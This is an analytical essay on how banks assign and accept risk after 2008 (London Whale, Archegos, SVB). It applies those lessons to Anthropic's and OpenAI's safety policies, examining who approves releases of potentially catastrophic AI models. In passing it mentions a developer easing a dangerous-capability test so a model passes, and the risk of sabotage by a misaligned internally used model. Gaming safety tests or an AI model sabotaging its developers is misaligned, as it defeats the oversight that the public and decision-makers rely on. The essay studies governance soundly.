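In 2014 the OCC, the US supervisor of national banks, issued its own guidelines, known as the heightened standards, for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. They cover the design of a bank's risk governance framework and the board's oversight of it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *OCC Proposes to Raise Threshold for Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards*, 2026).

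The OCC based the guidelines on the three lines model, with an independent risk department that sets the framework and monitors the bank's total risk. The combined limits of all the units must keep the bank within the risk appetite its board has approved. The bank must also have rules for reporting breaches of limits to the board, and in some cases to the OCC, and there must be consequences for the people who caused the breaches.

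The risk department is supposed to tell the board, or its risk committee, when its view of a risk differs significantly from the chief executive's, and when the chief executive fails to hold business units to the framework. This provision directly addresses the kind of failure that happened at Lehman, where the board heard about breaches from executives, who did not always say how large they were. A CRO with a duty to report disagreements has a better justification for going over the chief executive's head, though doing so may still end her career at the bank. Directors should also oppose management when a proposal could take the bank beyond its risk appetite.

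### Naming the person responsible

In Britain, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards focused more on who would be held accountable for a bad decision. In its final report, *Changing banking for good*, published in June 2013, it concluded that top bankers had avoided blame by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. After HBOS failed, for example, the regulator fined Peter Cummings, who had run the bank's corporate lending, but neither of the chief executives he had worked under.

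The Commission thought the three lines model had made this worse. It said the model gave banks a false sense of security, blurred responsibility and reduced risk control to box-ticking, and that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money. For example, a trader may assume the risk department would have objected to a dangerous position, while the risk officer assumes the trader knows the product and the auditors have tested the financial model.

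Defenders of the three-lines model, including internal auditors' professional bodies, generally reply that banks had applied it badly. The model makes business units responsible for their risks. If a bank underpays its risk staff or lets traders bully them, it should give those staff more power. International bank supervisors evidently agreed, because the Basel Committee kept the three lines in its 2015 principles on corporate governance. The firms in the Financial Stability Board's February 2013 review also said that business lines had become much more accountable for the risks they created.

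This defence has some merit, since a bank without a second line would be relying on the trader alone. But it is hard to disprove, because its defenders can blame any failure on bad application. The Commission criticised how the model tends to work in real banks, and if the model works only when the risk department is already powerful, the question of how to make the department powerful remains open.

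The Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, was Britain's attempt to make individuals responsible while keeping the three lines of defence. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and the bank must state in writing what that person is responsible for. The regime covers the chief executive, the CRO, the head of internal audit, the chairman of the risk committee and the heads of large business areas. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalize that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally voted to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but the government dropped this requirement before it took effect, so regulators must prove that the manager did not take them.

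A senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail can also be imprisoned for up to seven years, but only if the manager knew the decision might do so and behaved far less carefully than could reasonably be expected. A chief executive who sincerely trusted a AAA rating, as Charles Prince of Citigroup said he did, would probably not be guilty. On its own, the offence could encourage executives not to ask for worst-case estimates. The duty to take reasonable steps discourages this, because a manager who avoids finding out about a risk will struggle to show that they managed it.

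The penalties so far have been small. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two main UK financial regulators, found that Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank properly managed a supplier during a computer migration that went badly wrong in 2018. It fined him £81,620, and the embarrassment of a fine that size will matter more to an executive than the money.

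Personal responsibility of this kind also does little to reduce tail risk, because most managers who accept such a risk will never be investigated. The requirement that banks record who is responsible for each activity may be more useful, because it can help them discover, before anything goes wrong, that nobody is responsible for a particular activity.

### What the business lines kept

The reforms left most everyday decisions where they had been. A trader in 2016 could still trade all day without asking anyone, and the head of the trading division still answered for its risks and results. Business heads also kept some influence over their own limits. The Financial Stability Board wanted banks to consult them when dividing up their risk appetite, and business heads usually knew best how much profit a given limit would cost.

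Business units lost the right to set their own risk limits and to be the only ones measuring their risks. They also could no longer stay over a limit on their own authority, although the better-run banks had not allowed this before the crisis either. Units still owned their ordinary risks, within limits set by people who were not supposed to share in the unit's profits.

Regulators left these decisions to the banks. Supervisors set minimum capital, read board minutes and expected to hear about serious breaches, but each bank's own board approved its risk appetite. The power to accept a tail risk had moved up within the bank to its directors, who still answered mainly to shareholders.

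### Loosening in 2025 and 2026

The Senior Supervisors Group worried in 2009 that banks would not keep up their improvements once memories of the crisis faded and the pressure for revenue returned. In the United States, regulators have since begun to relax their own requirements. The OCC (2025) proposed in December to raise the asset threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. According to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026), this would reduce the number of banks covered from 38 to eight. Mondaq's *OCC proposes higher threshold for applying heightened standards* counts organizations instead of individual banks and puts the reduction at 31 to five. The OCC argues that the change would let it focus on the banks that pose the greatest risk to the system and let the others design frameworks that suit them. Those other banks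 could keep their CROs and risk committees, but the guidelines would no longer specify what powers the CROs and committees should have.

Bank supervision has also narrowed. In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) finalized rules that direct examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The rules set a higher threshold for formally criticizing a bank and leave the bank more of the responsibility for managing downside risk (Sanneh, 2026, *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*). In September the head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, said he was also limiting the number of days examiners can spend at banks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*).

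Britain has been more cautious. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed cutting the number of senior roles that need regulators' advance approval and removing the separate certification of less senior staff from legislation. Named executives would still answer for named parts of the bank. The Prudential Regulation Authority also cut the required deferral period for senior managers' bonuses to four years. Deferral lets a bank withhold a bonus if the risks taken to earn it turn out badly, so a shorter period weakens one of the few incentives managers have to look beyond their next few results.

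There is a reasonable case for some of this. The Parliamentary Commission had complained about box-ticking, and an examiner who spends a week on the wording of a policy has less time for the bank's loans. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the American regulators want examiners to look at material financial risks "rather than process and documentation concerns". But a fault in the process may be the only warning of a tail risk. Before the crisis, an examiner at UBS could have found that the desk's super-senior slices were missing from the main risk reports. Nobody had lost money on them yet, and by the bank's own measure they carried no risk, so the omission would have looked like a documentation concern.

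## Bank failures under the new rules, 2012 to 2023

JPMorgan Chase, Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank each had risk limits, a board risk committee and a chief risk officer (CRO) post when they ran into trouble. JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on a single portfolio in 2012, Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion on a single client in 2021, and Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023. All three carried on with the business while their official measurements showed breaches of limits for months or years, whereas UBS's main risk reports before the crisis had left out the dangerous position.

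JPMorgan's case is the weakest test of the reforms, because international supervisors and the OCC were still writing some of them in 2012. But the bank already had most of the arrangements that the reforms would require.

### JPMorgan and the London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. Most of the money was in fairly safe bonds, but traders in London also ran a portfolio of credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance against a company failing to pay its debts. The portfolio began as a hedge. The traders bought insurance on risky companies because it would pay out in a recession, when the bank's ordinary loans would be doing badly.

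At the end of 2011, senior managers wanted the portfolio to tie up less of the bank's capital. Closing the positions would have been expensive, so the traders sold insurance on safer companies instead. They expected these sales to offset the existing positions and the premiums to help pay for them.

The two sides had to be very different in size. If insurance on risky companies costs 5% a year and insurance on safe ones costs 1%, a trader has to sell $5 billion of insurance on safe companies to pay for $1 billion on risky ones. If both prices then rise by a tenth of a percentage point, the trader loses five times as much on the safe companies as they gain on the risky ones. In early 2012 prices moved against the portfolio, and the traders increased its face value from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months. Other firms noticed that somebody was dominating the market and nicknamed one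 of the traders the London Whale.

A US Senate subcommittee that investigated the losses counted more than 330 breaches of the investment office's limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. In January the portfolio pushed value at risk (VaR) for the entire bank above its $125 million limit. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase to $140 million, and staff told him that a new VaR model would soon end the breach. The investment office adopted the model at the end of January, which ended the breach and cut the office's VaR overnight from $132 million to $66 million, although the office had not sold anything.

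The bank's own task force later found that a spreadsheet error had caused part of the fall. To measure how much a price had moved, the spreadsheet was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new prices. It divided by their sum instead, which halved the apparent movement. A rise from 100 to 110, for example, would appear as a change of about 4.8% instead of 9.5%.

Another of the bank's risk measures gave a much better warning. It implied that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. In early March, a risk manager in the investment office wrote that the numbers "look like garbage", and the people who received the estimate treated it as a measurement error. The portfolio lost about $6.2 billion. The two figures were so close partly by luck, but the estimate was at least about the right size.

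On 23 March, the head of the office, Ina Drew, told the traders to stop trading. JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) records that the bank's central risk team took over the portfolio on 30 April and that the bank went back to the old VaR model.

Nobody at the bank seems to have accepted this risk, in the sense of looking at a credible estimate of the possible loss and deciding to go ahead. The traders built the position, and Drew's office let it grow despite repeated limit breaches. Dimon knew about one breach and approved a higher limit, but the increase was only $15 million, on a measure of losses on ordinary bad days. The risk manager who saw the $6.3 billion figure did not believe it.

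JPMorgan blamed poor "judgment, execution and escalation" within the investment office. *JPMorgan's London Whale review* (Gandel, 2013) argues that the bank's task force went easy on Dimon, the chief executive, and quotes its statement that its views on him were "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached". Executives investigating their own chief executive are unlikely to write anything else. The Senate subcommittee criticized the bank's leaders much more harshly and accused the bank of misleading investors and regulators. But the two investigations largely agree on the breaches and the change of model.

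### Changing the measure instead of the position

A unit that is over its limit can reduce its position or persuade someone to raise the limit, as Lehman Brothers did. JPMorgan's investment office instead kept both the position and the limit and changed how the bank calculated the risk, which attracts less attention.

This is hard to police because banks need to improve their models. Work on the new VaR model had started in 2011, before the worst breaches, and some staff honestly thought the old one exaggerated the risk. But the request for a new model came from the trading side. The bank's reviewers approved the model while the investment office was over its limit and pressing for a quick answer, and reviewers in that position know which answer would please their colleagues.

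JPMorgan could have applied a simple check by adjusting its VaR limit for the new model. The investment office's own limit was $95 million. If a new model gives half the old figure for the same portfolio, an unchanged limit allows a portfolio about twice as large. To keep the limit equally strict, the bank would have had to cut it to about $47.5 million. The portfolio's VaR of $66 million would then still have been 39% over the limit, as it was under the old model. A bank may have good reasons to want a larger portfolio, but someone should have to approve that increase as well as the better model.

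An AI developer could do the same thing by making a test for dangerous abilities easier to pass.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a New York investor whose earlier hedge fund had pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012. It did much of its business with Credit Suisse through swaps. If Archegos wanted to bet $100 million on a company's shares, the bank would typically buy the shares itself, pay Archegos any gains and collect any losses. Archegos put down a deposit, known as margin. If Archegos could not pay its losses, the bank would have to sell the shares and lose whatever the deposit did not cover.

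Until 2019 Archegos put down a deposit of about 20% of the value of its bets, on average. It then told Credit Suisse that another bank charged less, and Credit Suisse cut the standard rate to 7.5%. The deposit was also fixed in dollars. If the shares in a $100 million bet doubled, Credit Suisse would pay out the $100 million gain and hold the same $7.5 million deposit against $200 million of shares, so a 3.75% fall would use it up. The bank could demand a larger deposit on three days' notice, but Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) found that the business unit seemed not to intend to use this right, for fear of upsetting the client. The law firm Paul, Weiss wrote the report for a committee of the bank's directors after more than 80 interviews.

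The bank's credit risk department, which was independent of the business, had set two main limits on Archegos. The first was a $20 million limit on potential exposure, the most the bank would lose if the client defaulted, excluding the worst 5% of outcomes. Potential exposure was more than ten times the limit by April 2020 and just under $530 million in August. The second was a $250 million limit on the loss in a hypothetical market crash. In July 2020 the calculated loss reached $828 million.

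Staff found reasons to discount both figures. After the bank changed how it calculated potential exposure in January 2020, neither the business nor the risk department trusted the results for any client. The business also argued that the crash scenario was too harsh for a client who held easily sold shares in big companies. The risk department agreed to judge Archegos from September on a milder scenario called "Bad Week", but Archegos was still at nearly twice its limit.

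Credit Suisse was also moving Archegos's swaps from one of its British companies to another, which had a higher limit on losses under stress. During the move, the business and the credit risk department twice argued for a temporary increase in the first company's limit. A senior risk officer approved it without comment. Immediately after the move, Archegos exceeded the second company's $800 million limit as well.

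In January 2021 the risk department lowered Archegos's credit rating but recommended raising its limit for potential exposure to $50 million. It also raised the limit for the scenario to $500 million. The bank's guidance allowed clients with the new rating only $10 million of potential exposure, so the investment bank's CRO had to approve an exception, which he did in February. His approval was the closest anyone came to formally accepting the risk, but the limit he approved was a small fraction of the exposure Archegos had reached the summer before.

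By then the bank had set up a committee to look for clients like this one, whose risks were out of proportion to the revenue they brought in. In March 2020 a different fund, Malachite, had defaulted and cost Credit Suisse $214 million, about 31 times what the bank had earned from it over the whole relationship. The investment bank's CRO and chief operating officer co-chaired the committee.

At its first meeting, in September 2020, the committee heard about Archegos's large, concentrated positions and asked the risk department to report any changes and come back at a later meeting. It set no deadline for ending the breaches and did not discuss Archegos again until 8 March 2021. By then Archegos's positions with the bank had grown from $9.5 billion to about $20 billion, compared with $5 billion for the next-largest client of the same kind.

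This time the committee wanted Archegos moved "within the next couple of weeks" to a stricter system, in which the deposit would rise with the risk. If there was no progress by the middle of the following week, the business was to ask Archegos for another $250 million. The rules that already applied to Archegos's ordinary share trading would have required another $3 billion. The head of the business's own risk team had learned of that figure in February, and there is no sign that he told the risk department. He had asked for a less strict set of rules, which would have required about $1.3 billion.

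Archegos ignored the proposal and cancelled three follow-up calls. Between 11 and 19 March it asked for $2.4 billion of its spare margin back, and Credit Suisse paid, with approval from both the business and the risk department. The shares then fell, and Archegos defaulted on 26 March. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing about Archegos on the evening of 24 March.

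Archegos probably deceived Credit Suisse about the size of its positions elsewhere. That makes the size of the loss easier to excuse, but not the breaches, which the bank's own systems had been reporting for almost a year.

### Acceptance by delay

Credit Suisse risked $5.5 billion on Archegos without anyone deciding that it should. The business promised to negotiate, the risk department waited for the result, and the committee planned to return to the subject. Meanwhile the bank carried the same risk as if someone had approved it. This is acceptance by delay, in which an organization keeps a risk that is over its limit while it considers what to do, so nobody ever has to approve it.

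Each postponement can look sensible. Suppose a client has a 1% chance of defaulting in any week. When a manager asks for one more week to negotiate, a friendly negotiation may well be worth that risk. But after 24 weeks, roughly the time between the committee's two discussions, the chance of at least one default is 21% (1 − 0.99²⁴). Nobody asked the committee in September to accept a 21% risk of losing billions, and it would probably have refused.

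Delay can also make the decision harder. In September 2020, demanding a larger deposit might have driven Archegos to another bank and cost Credit Suisse some fees. By late February 2021, the analyst responsible for Archegos was worried that if several banks demanded larger deposits at once, it would have to sell its shares and prices would collapse. That risk gave a risk officer who had tolerated the breach for months a real reason to avoid pressing Archegos too hard.

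One remedy is to attach a consequence to the deadline. In September the committee could have said that if Archegos was still over its limits on 31 October, the bank would take no new trades from it and would use its right to demand more margin. The business would then have needed the committee's agreement to continue. As it was, the committee could not stop the trading unless the business cooperated. The March decision did attach a consequence, but the $250 million fallback was one-twelfth of what the existing rules would have required. After the loss, Credit Suisse imposed strict time limits on breaches.

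### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its deposits roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds. These carried little risk of default, but their value would fall if interest rates rose. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth about $76 for every $100 of face value if new bonds pay 4.5%. A bank can get the full $100 by holding such a bond until it matures, but if depositors withdraw their money before then, it has to sell the bond for $76.

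When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost a lot of value. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold some of them at a loss. The next day depositors, nearly all of whom had more in their accounts than the government insured, withdrew $42 billion and asked to withdraw about $100 billion more the day after. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

The Federal Reserve (2023), which had supervised the bank, reviewed its failure. Its first finding was that the directors and managers had failed to manage the bank's risks. The bank had broken its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. It also had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, while rates were rising fastest.

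The vacancy probably matters less than people tend to think. The breaches began years earlier, when the bank had a CRO, and the review criticized the directors for not getting adequate information about the risks and not holding managers to account. Someone in the post might have forced the subject onto the board's agenda in the summer of 2022, but by then the bonds had lost much of their value, and selling them would have meant admitting the loss.

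In April 2022 the bank dealt with one breach by changing its assumption about how long depositors would leave their money there. For example, a hypothetical bank has $100 billion of bonds with five years to run and $90 billion of deposits. If rates rise by two percentage points, the bonds earn $2 billion a year less than new ones would, a loss of about $10 billion over five years. Each year that depositors stay at the old, low rate saves the bank 2% of $90 billion, or $1.8 billion. If the bank assumes they will stay for two years, it calculates savings of $3.6 billion and a net loss of $6.4 billion. If it assumes five years, the savings rise to $9 billion and the net loss falls to $1 billion.

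Silicon Valley Bank lowered its estimated loss from $6.4 billion to $1 billion by assuming that its depositors would stay longer, without any change in its bonds or depositors. It had little evidence for this assumption, since most of the deposits were new and rising rates usually encourage people to move their money. The bank also loosened the assumptions of its stress tests for sudden withdrawals after failing them in 2022.

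JPMorgan's new model contained a mistake that somebody could find by checking the spreadsheet. Risk is easier to hide in an assumption about how depositors will behave in a future crisis, because that assumption is a matter of judgment. If a manager and a model reviewer disagree about it, neither can prove the other wrong.

Supervisors also accepted the risk by acting too slowly. The Federal Reserve admitted that its staff had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and had not done enough to make the bank quickly fix the problems they did find. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2022 supervisors began preparing a formal agreement requiring improvements, but they had not finished it by March 2023.

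The review blamed part of this slowness on the looser rules and less assertive supervision that followed a 2018 law. Michael Barr, who led the review, had taken up his post only in July 2022, so this criticism fell mostly on his predecessors. But the review also bluntly criticized the work of supervisors under Barr. An outside body that can see a breach and has the legal power to act may still spend months gathering more evidence, for much the same reasons as a committee inside the bank.

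### Risk officers who needed the business to agree

Risk staff at JPMorgan and Credit Suisse had substantial formal powers. Credit Suisse's risk department set Archegos's limits and rated its credit. In February 2021 it proposed that Archegos deposit another $1 billion. The business side replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business" and asked Archegos for $750 million. Archegos agreed to $500 million, most of which was spare margin the bank already held. Although the risk department had set the limit, the business side and its client negotiated what happened after a breach.

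Some junior staff saw the problem. In 2020 the analyst who covered Archegos told his supervisor that the business's own risk team had lost everyone he trusted to "have a backbone". A salesman who had looked after Archegos for several years now ran that team. The supervisor agreed, and when they raised the matter, the team told them it was making progress. More senior risk officers did not push harder. They repeated the business's arguments, including that a sudden demand might do lasting damage to the client relationship.

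JPMorgan's task force found something similar in the investment office, where some risk managers did not think they were independent enough to challenge the traders. The office's own CRO was new in early 2012 and still learning the job as the position grew. The bank's senior managers thought of the office as a cautious investor in good bonds and did not look closely at it. The central risk team took over the portfolio at the end of April, and the traders could not prevent it. The bank had always had the power to stop them but used it only after most of the damage was done.

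A formal veto would not have solved the problem at Credit Suisse, because the risk department approved several of the steps that made the loss worse. It agreed to the milder scenario and supported the higher ceiling, and the $2.4 billion could not leave the bank without its approval. It may have had no legal right to withhold that money, but it could have pressed the bank to use its right to demand a larger deposit, which Archegos would have had three days to pay under the bank's contract.

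Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos* reports that after the loss the bank removed nine executives, punished 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay, around 1.3% of the loss. The penalties were severe for the individuals and may make future managers more careful, but a bank can recover little of a large loss from the people who caused it.

### The losses that limits prevented

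Defenders of the post-crisis rules can object that these three cases were bound to look bad, because when a limit makes a desk cut its position, there is no loss and so no inquiry.

The objection is a good one, and even the report on Archegos contains signs that limits worked. Up to 2019, while deposits averaged 20%, the swaps never exceeded the limit on potential exposure. From 2017 the bank also required that no more than 75% of Archegos's bets be in one direction, whether on rising or falling prices. When Archegos exceeded that limit, it generally came back under it, though the bank sometimes gave it as long as five months. In 2020 the swap desk refused several times to take on more of certain shares without a larger deposit.

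In what is probably the best-documented success, the board risk committee of an unnamed firm refused to raise a VaR limit during the crisis. The firm told this story about itself in interviews with the Senior Supervisors Group, and nobody can know what it would have lost if the committee had agreed. That committee and Credit Suisse's both discussed a breach that a business wanted to keep, but the unnamed firm's committee chairman checked on the breach every week, while Credit Suisse's committee waited almost six months to return to it.

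Credit Suisse can also be compared with banks that did not fail, because several had Archegos as a client in the same week. Bloomberg notes that Credit Suisse lost far more than its Wall Street counterparts. Morgan Stanley reported a loss of $911 million, and Goldman Sachs described its own as immaterial. These differences suggest that the client's dishonesty does not fully explain Credit Suisse's loss. But they don't show that the other banks had better limits, because those banks also sold their shares sooner, while prices were higher.

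The comparison is even weaker for Silicon Valley Bank. Most American banks held bonds that lost value in 2022, and most survived. Some of the survivors may also have exceeded their limits and adjusted their assumptions, and survived only because their depositors were slower to leave.

It would help to count how breaches of risk limits end. A supervisor could use banks' records to sort several years of serious breaches by whether the unit reduced its position, the bank raised the limit, the measurement changed or the breach continued. Outsiders rarely see such records. The Senate subcommittee obtained JPMorgan's for four months of 2012. They listed more than 330 breaches, yet no one cut the portfolio until the losses had become too large to ignore.

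## Who accepts catastrophic risk under AI developers' policies

Banks could count their breaches because their limits were in dollars. AI developers have almost no comparable limits, and their safety policies use capability thresholds instead. Someone must then judge whether the remaining risk is low enough, and who makes that judgment matters even more without a numerical limit.

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic created a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. OpenAI created a Safety Advisory Group of its own senior staff. Both companies have since rewritten their policies, but executives still make the final decision.

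### Two executives at Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and its most worrying internal ones. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for its weak points. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or release models. Afterwards, they promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees Anthropic set up to hold the company to its public mission.

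In an ordinary case, the board and the Trust have only a right to hear about the decision afterwards. Under the October 2024 version, the two executives had to inform both bodies before going ahead with a deployment, so a trustee could at least raise concerns with the chief executive before the release.

Since the policy calls for both executives' approval, either can presumably block a release. That would give the RSO a veto, which Madelyn Antoncic never had at Lehman Brothers. But the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two, and it doesn't specify who appoints or can dismiss the RSO. For banks, Walker wanted the board to agree before anyone removed the chief risk officer (CRO).

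The policy does not name the RSO either. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, succeeding another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. A chief science officer understands the tests better than almost any outsider could. But he also helps lead the research that produces the models, and a co-founder's shares are worth more if the models sell. A bank would have trouble explaining to its supervisor why it had made a senior figure on the trading side its CRO.

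Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) makes sure that work under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy has enough resources, approves decisions, interprets the policy in doubtful cases, proposes changes to it and receives reports of violations. In a bank, several people in different lines of defense would share these duties. Anthropic has some checks on the RSO. Staff can take a report to an executive who does not work under the RSO, and a report about the RSO goes to at least one director. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sensible.

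The two executives do not have to keep the risk below any stated level, but their report must explain whether, and why, the benefits justify the risks. A bank would have no risk appetite in the Financial Stability Board's sense if its board approved any possible loss that managers thought worthwhile, because nobody would have decided in advance how much risk to accept.

### Decisions between two reports

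A bank's committee usually approves a particular limit or transaction, whereas Anthropic's approval procedure applies to a periodic report. If Anthropic publicly releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. The RSO must approve relevant deployment decisions, including such a release, but the policy does not specify whether the board and the Trust must receive the analysis in the same way as a full report.

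Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it concludes that a model it uses only internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. This requirement covers the risks of sabotage by a misaligned model and of automated research. Staff may be using the model throughout those 30 days. In its next Risk Report, the company must then explain how it decided on internal uses that no earlier report covered, and whether those decisions still look reasonable. Few developers promise outsiders this much about internal use, but the review comes after the decisions have been made.

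Anthropic may also depart from the safeguards it described between reports, as long as it tracks noteworthy changes and discloses them, generally in the next report. It should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. But if engineers loosened a filter the week after a report came out, the company might run with the looser filter for almost six months before the chief executive and the RSO had to sign anything that mentioned it. Credit Suisse kept its exposure to Archegos in a similar way, except that it at least had a limit whose breach showed up on a screen.

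### When other companies' risks count in favour of a release

Anthropic's rule that two executives decide has one important exception, which concerns marginal risk (the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already pose).

For example, suppose one company releases a model that creates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, and a second company then finishes an equally dangerous model. Almost anyone who could carry out an attack with the second model could already do so with the first, so the second release would raise the total only from 1 in 1,000 to 1.05 in 1,000, a marginal risk of 1 in 20,000. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would forbid the second release if it applied to the model's absolute risk, but allow it if it applied to the marginal risk.

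The second company is right that holding back would make the public hardly any safer. But once both models are out, the first company can make the same argument, because withdrawing its model would also lower the total risk by only one in 20,000. Each company can truthfully claim that it adds almost no risk, and their marginal risks together come to one in 10,000, yet the public faces a risk more than ten times as high.

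Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

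This makes marginal risk a much more useful argument inside the company than it used to be. So if a marginal risk analysis "plays a major role" in a decision to move forward, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, in addition to the chief executive and the RSO.

There is good reason to move this decision in particular, because the argument from marginal risk is most tempting when a rival has just released something and sales are at stake, which is when a chief executive's judgment is least reliable. Lehman's directors agreed to a higher risk limit because the firm had to compete. The argument also justifies more risk as competitors' models become more dangerous, with no natural limit. A person who gains nothing from the release is better placed to stop it.

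The words "major role" weaken the exception, however. If Anthropic judges the absolute risk from the industry's models to be high, and justifies going ahead "based partly" on marginal risk, its report must compare its models with competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public. It needs the extra approvals only if marginal risk plays a major role in that justification. Whether the role is major or only partial is a matter of interpretation, which the RSO handles, so the two executives whose power the exception limits get the first say on whether it applies. They can also avoid the extra approvals by relying less on the comparison with competitors and arguing that the benefits are large enough on their own.

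The board and the Trust receive the report afterwards and could object that it depended on marginal risk after all. This check works best if the directors and trustees read the report with that question in mind, and the model may already be in use by then.

Anthropic has also committed to delays in the opposite situation. If it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. A company that far ahead cannot cite competitors' risks to justify its own. Anthropic will similarly delay if all competitors with such models are demonstrably safe and it is not yet as safe as they are. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies.

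### The trustees and the directors

The Trust gained several of its powers only recently. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), an April revision let the trustees request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and required Anthropic to brief them regularly. The trustees can approve or reject a report when marginal risk is a major factor. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy itself, and the board approves them. The Trust has only a right to be consulted on those changes.

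An outside review is compulsory when a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each declare that the second condition holds, so the most worried of the four decides. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, but the effect is useful here because a review demanded by mistake takes only a few weeks of work. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. But they get the report within a week of the board and the Trust and have 30 days to comment, so their verdict may come after the decision.

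The Trust's influence over the board may matter more than any of this. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, would elect a growing share of the directors and eventually a majority, while shareholders would elect the rest. Trustees who thought the chief executive was accepting too much risk could then choose directors willing to replace him. This power is strong, but too slow to stop a release planned for next week. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

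It also means the two approvals needed for marginal risk are less independent than they look. If the trustees choose most of the directors, and both groups rely on the same report from two executives, they will tend to make the same mistakes.

### The chief executive at OpenAI

Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks".

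OpenAI first runs automated tests on a new model. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has reached the High or Critical capability threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the danger from existing ways of causing severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical threshold could introduce an unprecedented way of causing such harm.

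For a model at either threshold, staff write a second report, which covers the safeguards and assesses the residual risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger safeguards. Its recommendation goes to the chief executive, who should therefore have an assessment of the residual risk when deciding, which is closer to the textbook meaning of risk acceptance than anything that happened at Credit Suisse.

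OpenAI has thus partly separated the power to measure a risk from the power to accept it. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the advisory group decides. But the company's leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership can decline to reappoint a member who objects too often. Banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive did worse in Aebi and colleagues' small sample, and at OpenAI the chief executive or a delegate picks the whole group. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

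Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and the framework adds that the group cannot "filibuster". A company may need to act before a committee can meet, for instance to shut down a model that turns out to be dangerous. The rule is harder to defend for releases. Delay let Credit Suisse keep a risk it was already running, but delaying the release of a new model also delays the public's exposure to its risk. An advisory group that could stall a release until it had finished its work would have a weak form of veto, which OpenAI has deliberately ruled out.

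The framework does not restrict whom the chief executive may designate, so it could be the head of safety or the head of a product division. If the chief executive chose the head of a product division, ownership of catastrophic risk at OpenAI would be decentralized, without the fixed limits that banks tried to impose on their trading desks.

The board ranks above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

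### Rules that the decision-maker can change

One part of the framework nearly removes the decision from the chief executive. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must stop developing it further until the company has specified adequate safeguards for such a model. This rule works like the fixed ceiling that might have saved UBS, because it applies regardless of what anyone believes about the particular model.

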